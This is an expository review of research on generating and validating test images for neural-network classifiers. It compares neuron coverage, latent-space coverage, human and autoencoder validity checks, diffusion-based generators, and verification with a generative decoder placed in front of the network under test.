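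Diffusion models can generate detailed photographic images, but steering them towards images that make a vision model fail is harder. ControlNet steers a diffusion model by attaching a copy of part of it and training that copy on images paired with control signals, such as outlines or poses. Someone looking for unknown failures has no examples of them to train on. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which removes the need for a training dataset of paired images by training the copy afresh for every test image.

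1. The diffusion model makes an image from random noise. For object classes, the program checks that the network under test recognises the intended class.
2. A small trainable layer converts that network's output into a control signal for the copy. The copy's own output then modifies the layers of the original diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed. The connecting layers start with zero weights, so the copy has no effect at first.
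3. The program computes a loss with two parts. One is the pixel distance between the new image and the first one, and the other is low when the network under test gives a chosen wrong answer.
4. The program traces the loss back through every denoising step, adjusts the copy to reduce it and generates the image again. The experiments used 2,500 such steps per image.

Weissl and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers, a facial-attribute classifier and, on road scenes, the object detector YOLOv8. They compared HyNeA with Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN vectors, and GIFTbench, which recombines and mutates the latent vectors of a diffusion model. HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures in a similar amount of time, and people rated its images up to 90% more realistic.

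HyNeA therefore extends this kind of testing to scenes that Byun's VAEs could not handle. But it requires the gradients of the network under test, whereas SINVAD's boundary search needs only the network's outputs. HyNeA also alters the generator, so it can push the diffusion model towards images that the model would hardly ever produce by itself, while SINVAD can return only images that its fixed decoder produces. As in an ordinary pixel attack, the loss rewards small pixel changes that cause a wrong output. Whether the result is a realistic failure or a disguised attack depends on how strongly the fixed part of the model constrains it, and the ratings are the main evidence of which it is.

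### Why activated neurons are a poor measure of coverage

Even after finding a thousand failures, an engineer does not know how much of the relevant input space the tests have reached. For ordinary software, engineers often measure the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. The analogous measure for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image.

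However, very different test sets can get almost the same neuron coverage. In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) split a large set of handwritten digits by class and measured the coverage of each part. Neuron coverage was 73.3% or 73.4% for each digit alone and 73.5% for all ten together. By this measure, testing only with zeros would appear almost as thorough as testing with every digit.

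The score also depends on the network's design. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the sigmoid function always gives an output above 0, so with a threshold of 0 a single image activates nearly every neuron in a network that uses it. The same image covers far fewer neurons in a network that uses tanh, whose outputs can be negative, even if both networks are equally accurate. Retraining can also change the score, and developers may retrain a network hundreds of times.

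High neuron coverage does not reliably indicate good tests. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, cite research that found little correlation between neuron coverage and the quality of a test set. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated images to raise coverage and, according to Byun and colleagues, found that higher coverage came with fewer failures and less natural images. Running every line of ordinary code makes sense because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never executes, but the reason to activate every neuron is less clear because a network's errors seldom come from a single neuron.

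### Counting cells of the latent space

Manifold Combination Coverage measures the spread of the test images in latent space instead. A VAE's encoder q turns each image into d coordinates. The tester cuts each coordinate into k bins, placing the cuts so that every bin contains the same share of the training images. Each image then falls into one of kᵈ cells, and the coverage of a test set A is

μ(A) = (number of different cells that contain an image from A) / kᵈ.

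The formula does not include the network under test, so retraining the network does not change the score. A tester can decode a vector from an empty cell to see what kind of image is missing. When Byun and colleagues left out the digits 2 and 6 in a two-dimensional example, some of the empty cells decoded to those digits.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Each image fills one cell, so all 70,000 images in MNIST could cover at most 0.7% of them. Many cells may also combine values that never occur together in real images, which would make full coverage unattainable.

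A weaker requirement is to cover every combination of bins for a few coordinates at a time. Ten coordinates form 45 pairs, and with five bins per coordinate, each pair has 25 combinations, so there are 1,125 to cover. Each image covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so a test set needs at least 25 images. A test set that covers every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when three features appear together, such as a failure on thick, slanted digits with a broken stroke.

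Byun and Rayadurgam mention this version but did not test it. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa built a framework around the idea, using a VAE trained so that each coordinate corresponds to a separate feature. In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) generated tests from combinations of latent values and constrained the latent vectors geometrically to obtain rare images. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that CIT4DNN achieves 100% test adequacy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that generates an image for each required combination can cover them all by design.

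### Whether coverage predicts failures

Latent coverage distinguishes test sets that neuron coverage does not. Byun and Rayadurgam used eight latent coordinates with three bins each, which gives 6,561 cells. Images of a single digit covered 14% to 30% of the cells, and images of all ten digits covered 84%. This shows that the measure increases with variety, but a more varied test set does not necessarily find more faults.

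Byun and colleagues tested the connection between coverage and failures on nine networks, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a driving task in which the network predicts a steering angle from a dashboard image. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised the coverage, up to 10,000 images. The table compares the failure rates of these test sets with those of random selections, with coverage measured using seven coordinates and either five or six bins.

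| Task | Random selection | Five bins | Six bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11–12% | 7–8% | 7–8% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11% | 11–12% | 11–12% |
| Driving | 16–17% | 31–50% | 40–65% |

Selecting for coverage gave worse results than random selection on MNIST, made no real difference on CIFAR-10 and, with six bins, more than doubled the failure rate on driving images. Byun and colleagues attribute the success on driving images to the pool having been collected under different conditions from the training images, because a measure that scores novel images higher favours unfamiliar scenes. The number of coordinates may also matter. Seven is fewer than the 13 to 26 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, so the cells probably don't capture much of the variation in those photographs.

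A simpler method, which ranks the pool by the network's uncertainty and selects the most uncertain images first, found more failures on all nine networks. Its failure rates were 25% to 43% on CIFAR-10 and 56% to 78% on the driving task. Requiring coverage as well lowered these rates. *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) describes earlier work on ranking in which the top fifth of the images contained 80% of the failures.

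Ranking cannot entirely replace coverage, because it needs a large pool of images and does not show what the pool lacks. It also skews the selection towards hard cases. The coverage-based driving sets matched the training data's mix of steering angles more closely than random selections did, with similarity scores of 0.76 to 0.81 against 0.64, where 1 means identical. On present evidence, latent coverage is therefore more useful for assembling a balanced test set than for finding failures.

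### Images missing from the generator

Latent coverage measures spread only within the VAE's training data. Kang and colleagues warn that if a face dataset contains few people of one ethnicity, the VAE will rarely generate such faces, so SINVAD may miss a classifier's unfairness towards that group. The coverage score cannot reveal a missing group either, because its bins contain equal shares of the training images, and a group absent from those images leaves no empty cells.

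Images unlike the training data can also inflate the score. The encoder assigns coordinates to any array of pixels, including static, so every such image counts towards some cell. *TEASMA* (2023) therefore restricts Input Distribution Coverage to images that follow the same distribution as the VAE's training set. A tester must remove all other images before measuring coverage, although some of them, such as the first photographs from a new airport, may be the ones that most need testing.

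The synthetic runway images that Dario and colleagues examined contain no fog or rain. Nothing in them would lead a VAE to learn a coordinate for visibility, so a set of test images could fill every cell of the latent space without including an approach in fog.

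## Whether people recognise the generated test images

Programs that search for test images report a failure when the classifier's prediction differs from the label of the starting image. This is a real error only if the new image still shows something the classifier is meant to recognise and the original label is still correct. Most generators assume both without checking. Riccio and Tonella tested these assumptions by showing generated images to 220 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk and comparing their answers with the results of two automatic validators.

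Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers and on ImageNet. Because this took a lot of computation, they used one class per task, the digit 5 for both digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet. Each generator made 100 images per digit task and 20 for ImageNet, and the classifier gave every image a label other than 5 or pizza. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that it showed none. An image counted as valid if both people chose a class and as invalid if neither did. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images for which only one person chose a class.

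### Three kinds of generator

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, covers part of it with a small patch of random pixels, or alters small squares at random positions. DLFuzz adds faint noise computed to make a wrong answer more likely. Both also try to raise neuron coverage.

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations both use a generative model to create test images. SINVAD changes the latent vector, while Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of the generator's first layers and keeps them within the range observed during training. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella used BigGAN as the generative model for both methods.

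DeepJanus edits a hand-made model of the image. It converts a digit into vector graphics, in which a few control points define the curves. It then moves those points and converts the result back into pixels. Riccio and Tonella found no comparable model of a pizza, so they did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet.

### How an autoencoder rejects an image

Both automatic validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE encodes an image x and decodes it into a copy x̂. The copy is worse when x is unlike the training images, so the validator rejects x if the copy is too poor. The validators differ in how they measure the copy's quality and where they set the threshold for rejecting x.

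SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, measures the reconstruction error e(x), the difference between x and x̂. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on the training images. The limit θ then follows from the share of normal images that the tester is willing to reject by mistake. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, which means

P(e(x) > θ) = 0.0001

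under the fitted curve.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces the other validator, DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation). Its decoder outputs a mean and a spread for each pixel instead of a single value, which gives a probability for the original image. The tester must supply a second dataset that DAIV should reject, such as the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST when the task is to read digits, and DAIV uses the limit that best separates the two datasets. With digits and clothing, it misjudged fewer than 2% of either. But a shirt differs from a digit far more than a spoiled digit does, so this result does not show that DAIV can recognise a spoiled digit.

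### Valid images that changed their label

The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, averaged over the three tasks, and agreed with people on 78%. The table gives the share of images that people judged valid, then the share of those that people still labelled as a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
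| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Most people thought SINVAD's images looked like real house numbers, but hardly any still looked like a 5. In one example, the 5 had become a 1, and the classifier correctly did not label it a 5. SINVAD's search favours images on the border between classes but does not stop them from crossing it.

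These shares imply about 114 confirmed classifier errors among the 500 house-number images. The other images had changed into a different digit or become unrecognisable, or the two assessors disagreed about them. Counting all 500 as failures would overstate the number of confirmed errors more than fourfold.

The generators may not have caused all of the lost labels. Only half of DLFuzz's valid house numbers kept their label, yet its noise is barely visible and should not make a 5 look like another digit. Some people probably misread the photographs, which are small and blurred and sometimes include neighbouring digits. Riccio and Tonella give no figures for unaltered house numbers, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the generators.

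The discarded images, on which the two assessors disagreed, made up about a quarter to a third of each generator's house numbers. If a valid input is one that a person can confidently label, an image on which two people disagree is doubtful at best. Counting these images as invalid would lower SINVAD's validity on house numbers from 90% to 67%.

### Where the validators and people disagreed

Both validators accepted all of SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, but people judged only 60% of them valid. That figure is 6 of the 10 images on which the assessors agreed, out of 20 assessed, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 26% to 88%. Riccio and Tonella's explanation is still plausible. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to copy almost any combination of edges and textures, so a picture made of familiar fragments gets a good score even if the fragments form no object.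 DAIV was also supposed to reject a dataset of celebrity photographs, but the VAE copied many of these well too, so no threshold separated them cleanly from ImageNet.

DeepJanus's house numbers produced the opposite disagreement. DAIV rejected all 100 images, and SelfOracle accepted only one, which people rejected. Of the 76 images on which people agreed with one another, they judged 46 (61%) valid. DeepJanus keeps a digit's outline but draws it in black and white, and the VAEs were trained only on colour photographs. People can read a black-and-white digit even if they have never seen one on a house.

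The same thing happened on MNIST, whose digits all have a perfectly black background. DeepXplore and DLFuzz leave faint traces in that background. Both validators accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's digits, while people accepted 81%.

The overall agreement of 78% overstates how useful the validators were. Most generated images were valid, so a validator that accepted everything would also agree with people most of the time. On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 80 images, so their 87% agreement is just the average share that people found valid. A better measure is how many invalid images the validators rejected. Of the 95 images that people rejected across the study, 30 were DeepJanus's house numbers, a group that the validators rejected almost entirely. Of the other 65, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle rejected none. On this evidence, a tester who filters images with SelfOracle would discard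 unusual but readable images and keep nearly all of the meaningless ones.

### Why small pixel changes score well

DLFuzz did best on validity, with at least 96% on every task. This is unsurprising, because its images are existing photographs with a little noise added. A program that returned its starting images unchanged would do just as well. High validity means that few tests are wasted, but it does not show that the tests reach parts of the relevant input space that the original dataset missed. Geng and colleagues found that small pixel changes to known images hardly ever produce other real ones.

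Larger pixel changes do not solve this. DeepXplore's brightness change turned some pictures almost entirely white or black, and people could no longer recognise them. Neither program limits the total distance from the starting image, so several small steps can together make a picture unrecognisable. Riccio and Tonella suggest such a limit, which would protect validity but narrow the search further.

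They also suggest combining the methods by making new images with a generative model, filtering them with a validator, and then giving them to a program that adds faint noise. This would spread the tests over more of the relevant input space, but the failures would still mostly reveal sensitivity to noise rather than difficulty with an unusual pose or handwriting. The combined method also depends on a validator that can recognise bad images, which neither DAIV nor SelfOracle did reliably.

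Generative models produce more novel images, but they also need limits. Feature Perturbations kept its values within the range seen in training, and people accepted all 20 of its pizza images. SINVAD used the same BigGAN without that restriction, which Riccio and Tonella think is probably why its images were worse.

### Invalid images and coverage scores

Dola and colleagues had already tested three popular generators on four digit classifiers and four house-number classifiers. The generators were DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which looks for inputs that activate chosen neurons. DAIV's VAE classified 42% of the tests as invalid on average, including every test from DeepConcolic.

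No person judged these images, and the result depends heavily on the validator. DAIV rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits on three of the networks and less than 1% on the fourth. When Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, it rejected all of them. In the later study, whenever people agreed about a DLFuzz digit, they accepted it. The 42% is therefore a better estimate of how many tests lie outside the data distribution than of how many images are unrecognisable.

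These images can nevertheless distort coverage. In ordinary software, invalid input mostly runs error-checking code, whereas a neural network processes valid and invalid images with largely the same neurons. In an example from Dola and colleagues, 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 69% of the neurons in a small digit classifier, 100 invalid ones activated 67%, and the two sets together activated 81%. A tester aiming for high coverage would therefore have a reason to keep the invalid images.

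They compared valid and invalid tests on eight networks, using three generators and four coverage measures. In 72% of these comparisons, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones. A third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests, so all of these automatically count towards the 72%. Without DeepConcolic, the share falls to just under 60%. This is further evidence against the still common idea that higher coverage means better tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes the link between coverage and finding errors as the field's underlying assumption.

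Dola and colleagues then built the validity check into the search. Where DeepXplore changes an image x to increase a score f(x), their version increases

f(x) + λ · p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the VAE gives to the image and λ sets how much this counts. The program keeps only images whose probability is above DAIV's limit. It found 5.6 times as many valid digits as DeepXplore, and the average time per valid test, over both datasets, fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE guided the search and judged its results, so the experiment cannot show whether people would find the images more recognisable. Dola and colleagues also avoided datasets on which generative models are known to misjudge density. For example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher densities to house numbers than to its own kind of image.

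### Diffusion models in the same search

Riccio and Tonella compared complete programs, so a difference between two of them could come from the generative model or from the search. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, separated the two by using one genetic algorithm with VAEs, GANs and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The search minimises

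f(x) = p(expected class) − highest p(any other class),

where p is the classifier's confidence. A negative value means that the classifier has changed its answer. The algorithm resembles SINVAD's, but it doubles the noise when the score stops improving and keeps every latent value within the range seen in training.

Each model supplied 100 starting images per task, and the search used only those the classifier initially got right. Maryam and colleagues then asked 364 people about the resulting failures. The table shows, for the larger of two noise settings, how many of the 100 starting images led to a failure that was valid and kept its label.

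| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| House numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 | 44 | 63 |

Diffusion did best on the photographs of objects and worst on the digits. Maryam and colleagues summarise its advantage on complex tasks as up to 80% more valid, label-preserving images. This matches the pizza results at the smaller noise setting, where diffusion produced 65 such images and the GAN produced 36. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-10, with 37 from diffusion and 5 from the GAN. In the text, they call this a factor of 32, but the counts give a factor of about 7.

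The choice of model had a less consistent effect on house numbers. At the smaller noise setting, the diffusion model produced 15 usable images from 100 starting images, the VAE 7 and the GAN 5. No model produced more than 15 at either setting. More noise did not consistently lower the share of images that people judged valid, and in several cases raised it.

Some of the VAE's low counts reflect poor starting images. The classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears, compared with 87 from diffusion, and the search never used the rest. When the VAE produced a valid image, the image often kept its label. At the smaller setting, 21 of its 23 valid pizzas were still pizzas. Diffusion had more trouble with teddy bears. At the larger setting, people judged 94% of its teddy bear failures valid, but only 56% of those still showed a teddy bear.

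The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of model type. The VAEs and GANs were trained on the same images as the classifier, while Stable Diffusion was pretrained on a vast collection of other images and then briefly fine-tuned on each task. Its advantage may come partly from that pretraining. Stable Diffusion also takes about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, roughly 1,100 times as long as the GAN.

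HyNeA, a different way of steering diffusion, did better in a 2026 study with human judges. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the original object was still present in ImageNet pictures from three generators. Participants said yes for 79% of the pictures from HyNeA, 46% of those from GIFTbench, the diffusion generator from the 2024 benchmark, and 29% of those from the GAN-based Mimicry. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and they saw 20 pictures from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and just 4 from GIFTbench. Their agreement was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large enough to be believable, but a few more pictures could easily change the figure for GIFTbench.

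### Replacing the human judge

Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers look for substitutes. *XMutant* (2025) checks its images with SelfOracle, citing that tool's high agreement with people, but also uses human assessors to check validity and label preservation. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) presents a validator that combines several measures of how much an image has changed and is trained on a selection of images labelled by people. The paper reports an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier validators given the same amount of human work.

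Similarity to the starting image does not guarantee that people will accept a generated image. Merabishvili and colleagues showed people only images that met fixed limits on similarity and on the classifier's confidence, yet people still rejected more than half of the MNIST images made without truncation.

Weissl and colleagues found that FID followed human ratings of realism closely, with a rank correlation of 0.82, as they varied one setting of HyNeA. They therefore used FID instead of people when tuning the generator for faces and road scenes. In Liu and colleagues' work, however, FID could not replace human raters. FID also scores whole collections of images, so a tester cannot use it to check whether a particular image still contains a pedestrian.

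Detect, a program from Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, does not assume that the label survives. It changes one control of a StyleGAN generator at a time, such as the one that adds glasses to a face, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, identifies what has changed. If the feature is irrelevant to the task, the label should stay the same. The program then reports a fault when

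|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ,

where F is the classifier's raw score for the original class, x′ is the changed image and τ is a chosen limit. If the feature does matter, Detect searches for the point at which the classifier changes its answer and has the vision-language model label the new image.

A glasses detector should not respond to a change in someone's eyebrows. However, StyleGAN's controls are not fully independent, so changing the glasses may also alter the eyebrows or the shading. Chen and colleagues treat such a change as relevant and ignore the side effects. Some of the classifier's response may therefore come from a feature the tester did not intend to change.

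## A generative model placed in front of the network under verification

Searching a latent space can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. A proof must cover every image in a set, so the problem given to the verifier must include a description of that set. Toledo and colleagues do this with distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV). They attach the decoder of a VAE to the front of the network under verification and verify the two as a single network, so the original network receives only images that the decoder generates.

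### Joining the decoder to the network

Let N be the network under verification and M the decoder, which turns a latent vector z with d entries into an image. Without DFV, a property that must hold everywhere requires N(x) to satisfy a condition Q for every array of pixels x. DFV replaces this with

for all z in [−c, c]ᵈ: Q(N(M(z))).

The box [−c, c]ᵈ contains every vector whose entries all lie between −c and c. The tools accept only bounded inputs, so they need a limit like this. A VAE's latent vectors roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so c is the limit in standard deviations for each coordinate.

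An engineer trains M beforehand. The algorithm then takes N, M, the property, a falsifier or verifier, and a value for c.

1. Build the joined network N′(z) = N(M(z)), whose first layers are those of M.
2. Rewrite the property so that it covers every z in the box. If the property has a condition P on the image, it becomes P(M(z)) → Q(N′(z)).
3. Run the chosen tool on N′ and the rewritten property.
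4. If the tool finds a vector z that violates the property, decode it and report the image M(z). Otherwise report the tool's answer, which is either "valid" or "unknown".

The image is now an intermediate result inside N′, so the joined network needs an extra connection that forwards M(z) for the tool to check a condition on the image. Toledo and colleagues' experiments used only properties without such a condition.

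The tools need no changes. The decoder consists of ordinary layers, so N′ is a longer network, and a box of latent vectors has the same form as a box of pixel values around a photograph. Attack algorithms also work as before. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns it to the box whenever a step leaves it. Here PGD uses the chain rule through M to compute the gradient with respect to z, so it changes z and can reach only images that M generates.

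Two programs, DNNF and DNNV, handle the conversion. DNNF rewrites a property as an equivalent set of local robustness problems, so attacks limited to changing labels can be used. DNNV translates the network and the property into each verifier's format, as *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes. DNNF only looks for counterexamples and never proves a property, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021).

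The verifiers do restrict the design of M. Two of the three in the study supported only one activation function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), but VAE decoders usually end in a sigmoid, a smooth curve that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1. Toledo and colleagues replaced it with

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − x/4)),

a straight ramp that rises from 0 at x = −2 to 1 at x = 2. This takes two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

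### Twenty properties of a clothing classifier

Toledo and colleagues first tried DFV on a small Fashion-MNIST classifier. They wrote 20 properties that compare its scores for different kinds of clothing. One of the ten "type A" properties states that for every image x that the network labels a sneaker,

|N(x)_sneaker − N(x)_shirt| > |N(x)_sneaker − N(x)_sandal|.

Sneaker has the highest score on these images, so the inequality means that sandal must score higher than shirt. The ten "type B" properties drop the condition on the label and require such an inequality for every image.

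These properties do not depend on the true label, so DFV avoids the problem of lost labels that Riccio and Tonella found. But a counterexample can be an image that the network classifies correctly. For example, a good picture of a sandal can violate the type B version of the property above if the network is very confident, because the sandal score is then far above the sneaker score, while the sneaker and shirt scores are both low and close together.

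So that every tool could run, Toledo and colleagues gave the decoder only two latent dimensions, which determine all 784 pixels, and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. They ran four falsifiers (DeepFool, BIM, FGSM and PGD) and three verifiers (Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum) five times on each property, with c = 3 and a limit of one hour per run. The table shows how many of each tool's 100 runs found a counterexample and how many ran out of time, as listed in their appendix.

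| Tool | Found, network alone | Found, with decoder | Timed out, network alone | Timed out, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 74 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| BIM | 73 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| FGSM | 71 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD | 85 | 71 | 15 | 29 |
| Neurify | 59 | 7 | 40 | 93 |
| VeriNet | 49 | 2 | 51 | 98 |
| nnenum | 61 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder made the counterexamples look more like the training images. Without it, the falsifiers produced counterexamples that looked like random noise, and the verifiers produced ones with larger blocks of similar pixels but no recognisable object. With the decoder, most bore some resemblance to boots, trousers, sandals or other training images, and a few were easy to identify. The median similarity score, described below, rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6.

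Toledo and colleagues conclude that the decoder had no major effect on running time. That is true of the times they plot, which include only runs that found a counterexample, but Neurify's timeouts rose from 40 to 93 and VeriNet's from 51 to 98. The 1,568 ReLUs in the ramps at the end of the decoder may be partly responsible, since each can switch on or off within the box and a verifier has to account for both cases.

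For some properties, the tools found counterexamples only without the decoder. Toledo and colleagues argue that these were probably invalid, which is plausible because they looked like noise. The network may still violate those properties on real clothing, because a decoder this small cannot generate most clothes. For at least one other property, the tools found counterexamples only with the decoder. Every image the decoder makes is also in the full pixel space, so the search without the decoder could have found these counterexamples but missed them.

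### Whether nnenum proved anything

According to Toledo and colleagues, nnenum also proved 25 problems when they added the decoder. This would be the experiment's most important result, because it would mean that a verifier can prove properties over the relevant images that it cannot prove over all images.

The 25 must be runs, because there were only 20 properties. Each tool's results in the appendix add up to 100, which is 20 properties times five runs. If all five runs on each property ended the same way, the 25 runs correspond to five properties.

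The appendix also contradicts the claim that these were proofs. Verifiers return "sat" when they find a counterexample and "unsat" when they prove that none exists. For nnenum with the decoder, the appendix lists 64 sat, 0 unsat, 25 unknown and 11 errors. It lists no unsat results for any other tool. The table may list the proofs under the wrong heading, or nnenum may have finished without an answer and the paper misreports this. Toledo and colleagues have published the study's data and code, so other researchers could check which.

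The comparison with the original network has another flaw. Without the decoder, nnenum found counterexamples in 61 runs and stopped with an error in the other 39, so it may have crashed on some of the problems that it supposedly could not prove.

The claim is simple to check because there are only two latent dimensions. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points covers the square from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.006, and a computer can quickly run the resulting million small images through the classifier. A violation at any point would refute the supposed proof. Finding none would make the claim much more believable without proving it.

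### What the similarity score rewards

Toledo and colleagues judged the counterexamples by their mean reconstruction similarity. A separate VAE encodes an image x and decodes it 100 times, with a different random latent vector from the encoder's distribution each time. The score is the average similarity between x and the copies x̂ᵢ:

MRS(x) = (1/100) · Σ SSIM(x, x̂ᵢ), summing over i = 1, …, 100.

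SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The scoring VAE had 100 latent dimensions and was much larger than the decoder in DFV, but both were trained on Fashion-MNIST.

Most of DFV's counterexamples scored above the median for real test images. Toledo and colleagues take this as a sign that the counterexamples come from the data distribution. But images from a 24-neuron decoder are hardly more typical of clothing than photographs of clothing, so the score must also depend on something other than how typical an image is.

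One likely answer is smoothness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) notes that VAE copies tend to be blurred and have large errors even for images like those in the training data. A photograph of a patterned shirt scores badly because the copy loses the pattern, while a blurred image can score better because it has little detail to lose.

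Less varied images also seem to score higher. In a second experiment, Toledo and colleagues ran PGD with 90 decoders that had between 1 and 32 latent dimensions. Those with one or two dimensions had slightly higher scores, which the researchers attribute to less diverse but good-quality images. A decoder with one latent dimension can only make images along a single curve, so it misses nearly all the variety in clothing, but this does not lower its score. Some of the lower scores were justified, because the larger latent spaces also produced odd images, such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt.

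The score also did not fall steadily as the search moved away from the centre of the latent space. For a decoder with eight latent dimensions, the median was 0.80 at c = 0.25, fell to 0.68 at c = 1.25 and was back above 0.75 at c = 4. A measure of how typical an image is should have kept falling, because the largest box includes vectors much further from the centre than nearly all those used in training.

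A high score does not even show that the image contains clothing. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST produced high-quality copies of handwritten digits, which were not in its training data.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that an autoencoder with only linear layers, the simplest case, can perfectly reconstruct images unlike any it was trained on. After training, such a network projects every image onto a flat surface through the data. The projection leaves any image already on that surface unchanged, however far it is from the training images. In experiments, they also found similar failures in non-linear autoencoders, both far from the training data and in the gaps between groups of it, so a cross between a boot and a bag could score well.

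Low scores are more informative. The counterexamples from the network alone scored badly and looked like noise. The experiment is good evidence that DFV gets rid of counterexamples that look like noise, but only weak evidence that the remaining images are realistic. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that both the score and their own visual judgement could mislead, and say they plan to ask other people.

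### From clothing to a drone's camera

The third experiment used DroNet, a network of about 475,000 neurons that steers a drone. It takes a 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image and predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision. Toledo and colleagues tested ten properties based on the idea that the drone should not turn sharply when a collision is unlikely. For example, if the predicted probability is at most 0.1, the steering angle must be within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Between 0.1 and 0.2 the limit is 10 degrees, and it rises in steps to 90 degrees as the probability increases.

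PGD was run five times per property on DroNet alone, on DroNet with a VAE decoder in front, and on DroNet with a GAN generator in front. Both generative models had 512 latent dimensions.

| Model in front of DroNet | Runs with a violation (of 50) | Properties violated (of 10) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 321 s |
| VAE decoder | 28 | 6 | 146 s |
| GAN generator | 9 | 2 | 259 s |

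The differences in time were not statistically significant. Without a generative model, the counterexamples looked like noise and never scored above 0.11. With one, they contained roads, trees or horizon lines and scored at least 0.42. The VAE's images were blurrier than the GAN's, which had sharper lines but fewer recognisable road features.

Falsification with DFV therefore works on a fairly large network, but the result depends heavily on the generative model. At least four properties that PGD violated with the VAE were not violated with the GAN, although both models were trained on the same photographs. An engineer who used only the GAN would have had a much better impression of DroNet. The extra violations found with the VAE could be real failures on scenes that the GAN cannot generate, or they could result from the VAE's blur. The properties are also only rules of thumb, since a turn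 of more than 5 degrees may be correct on an empty road with a bend.

Toledo and colleagues did not attempt a proof in the drone experiment. They left the verifiers out of both later experiments because the verifiers could not handle networks and generative models of this size. The generative model can be larger than the network under verification. They list 3.84 million neurons for the GAN's generator, eight times as many as for DroNet. Two years later, *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (2023) reported that most formal verification still did not use generative models.

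### How much of the latent distribution the box holds

A proof covers only latent vectors inside the box, so it matters how likely a random vector is to fall there. Toledo and colleagues state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That figure is the probability that a single normally distributed number lies within 5 standard deviations of its mean. They apply it to a ball of radius 5 around the origin of the latent space, but it is correct for such a ball only if the latent space is one-dimensional.

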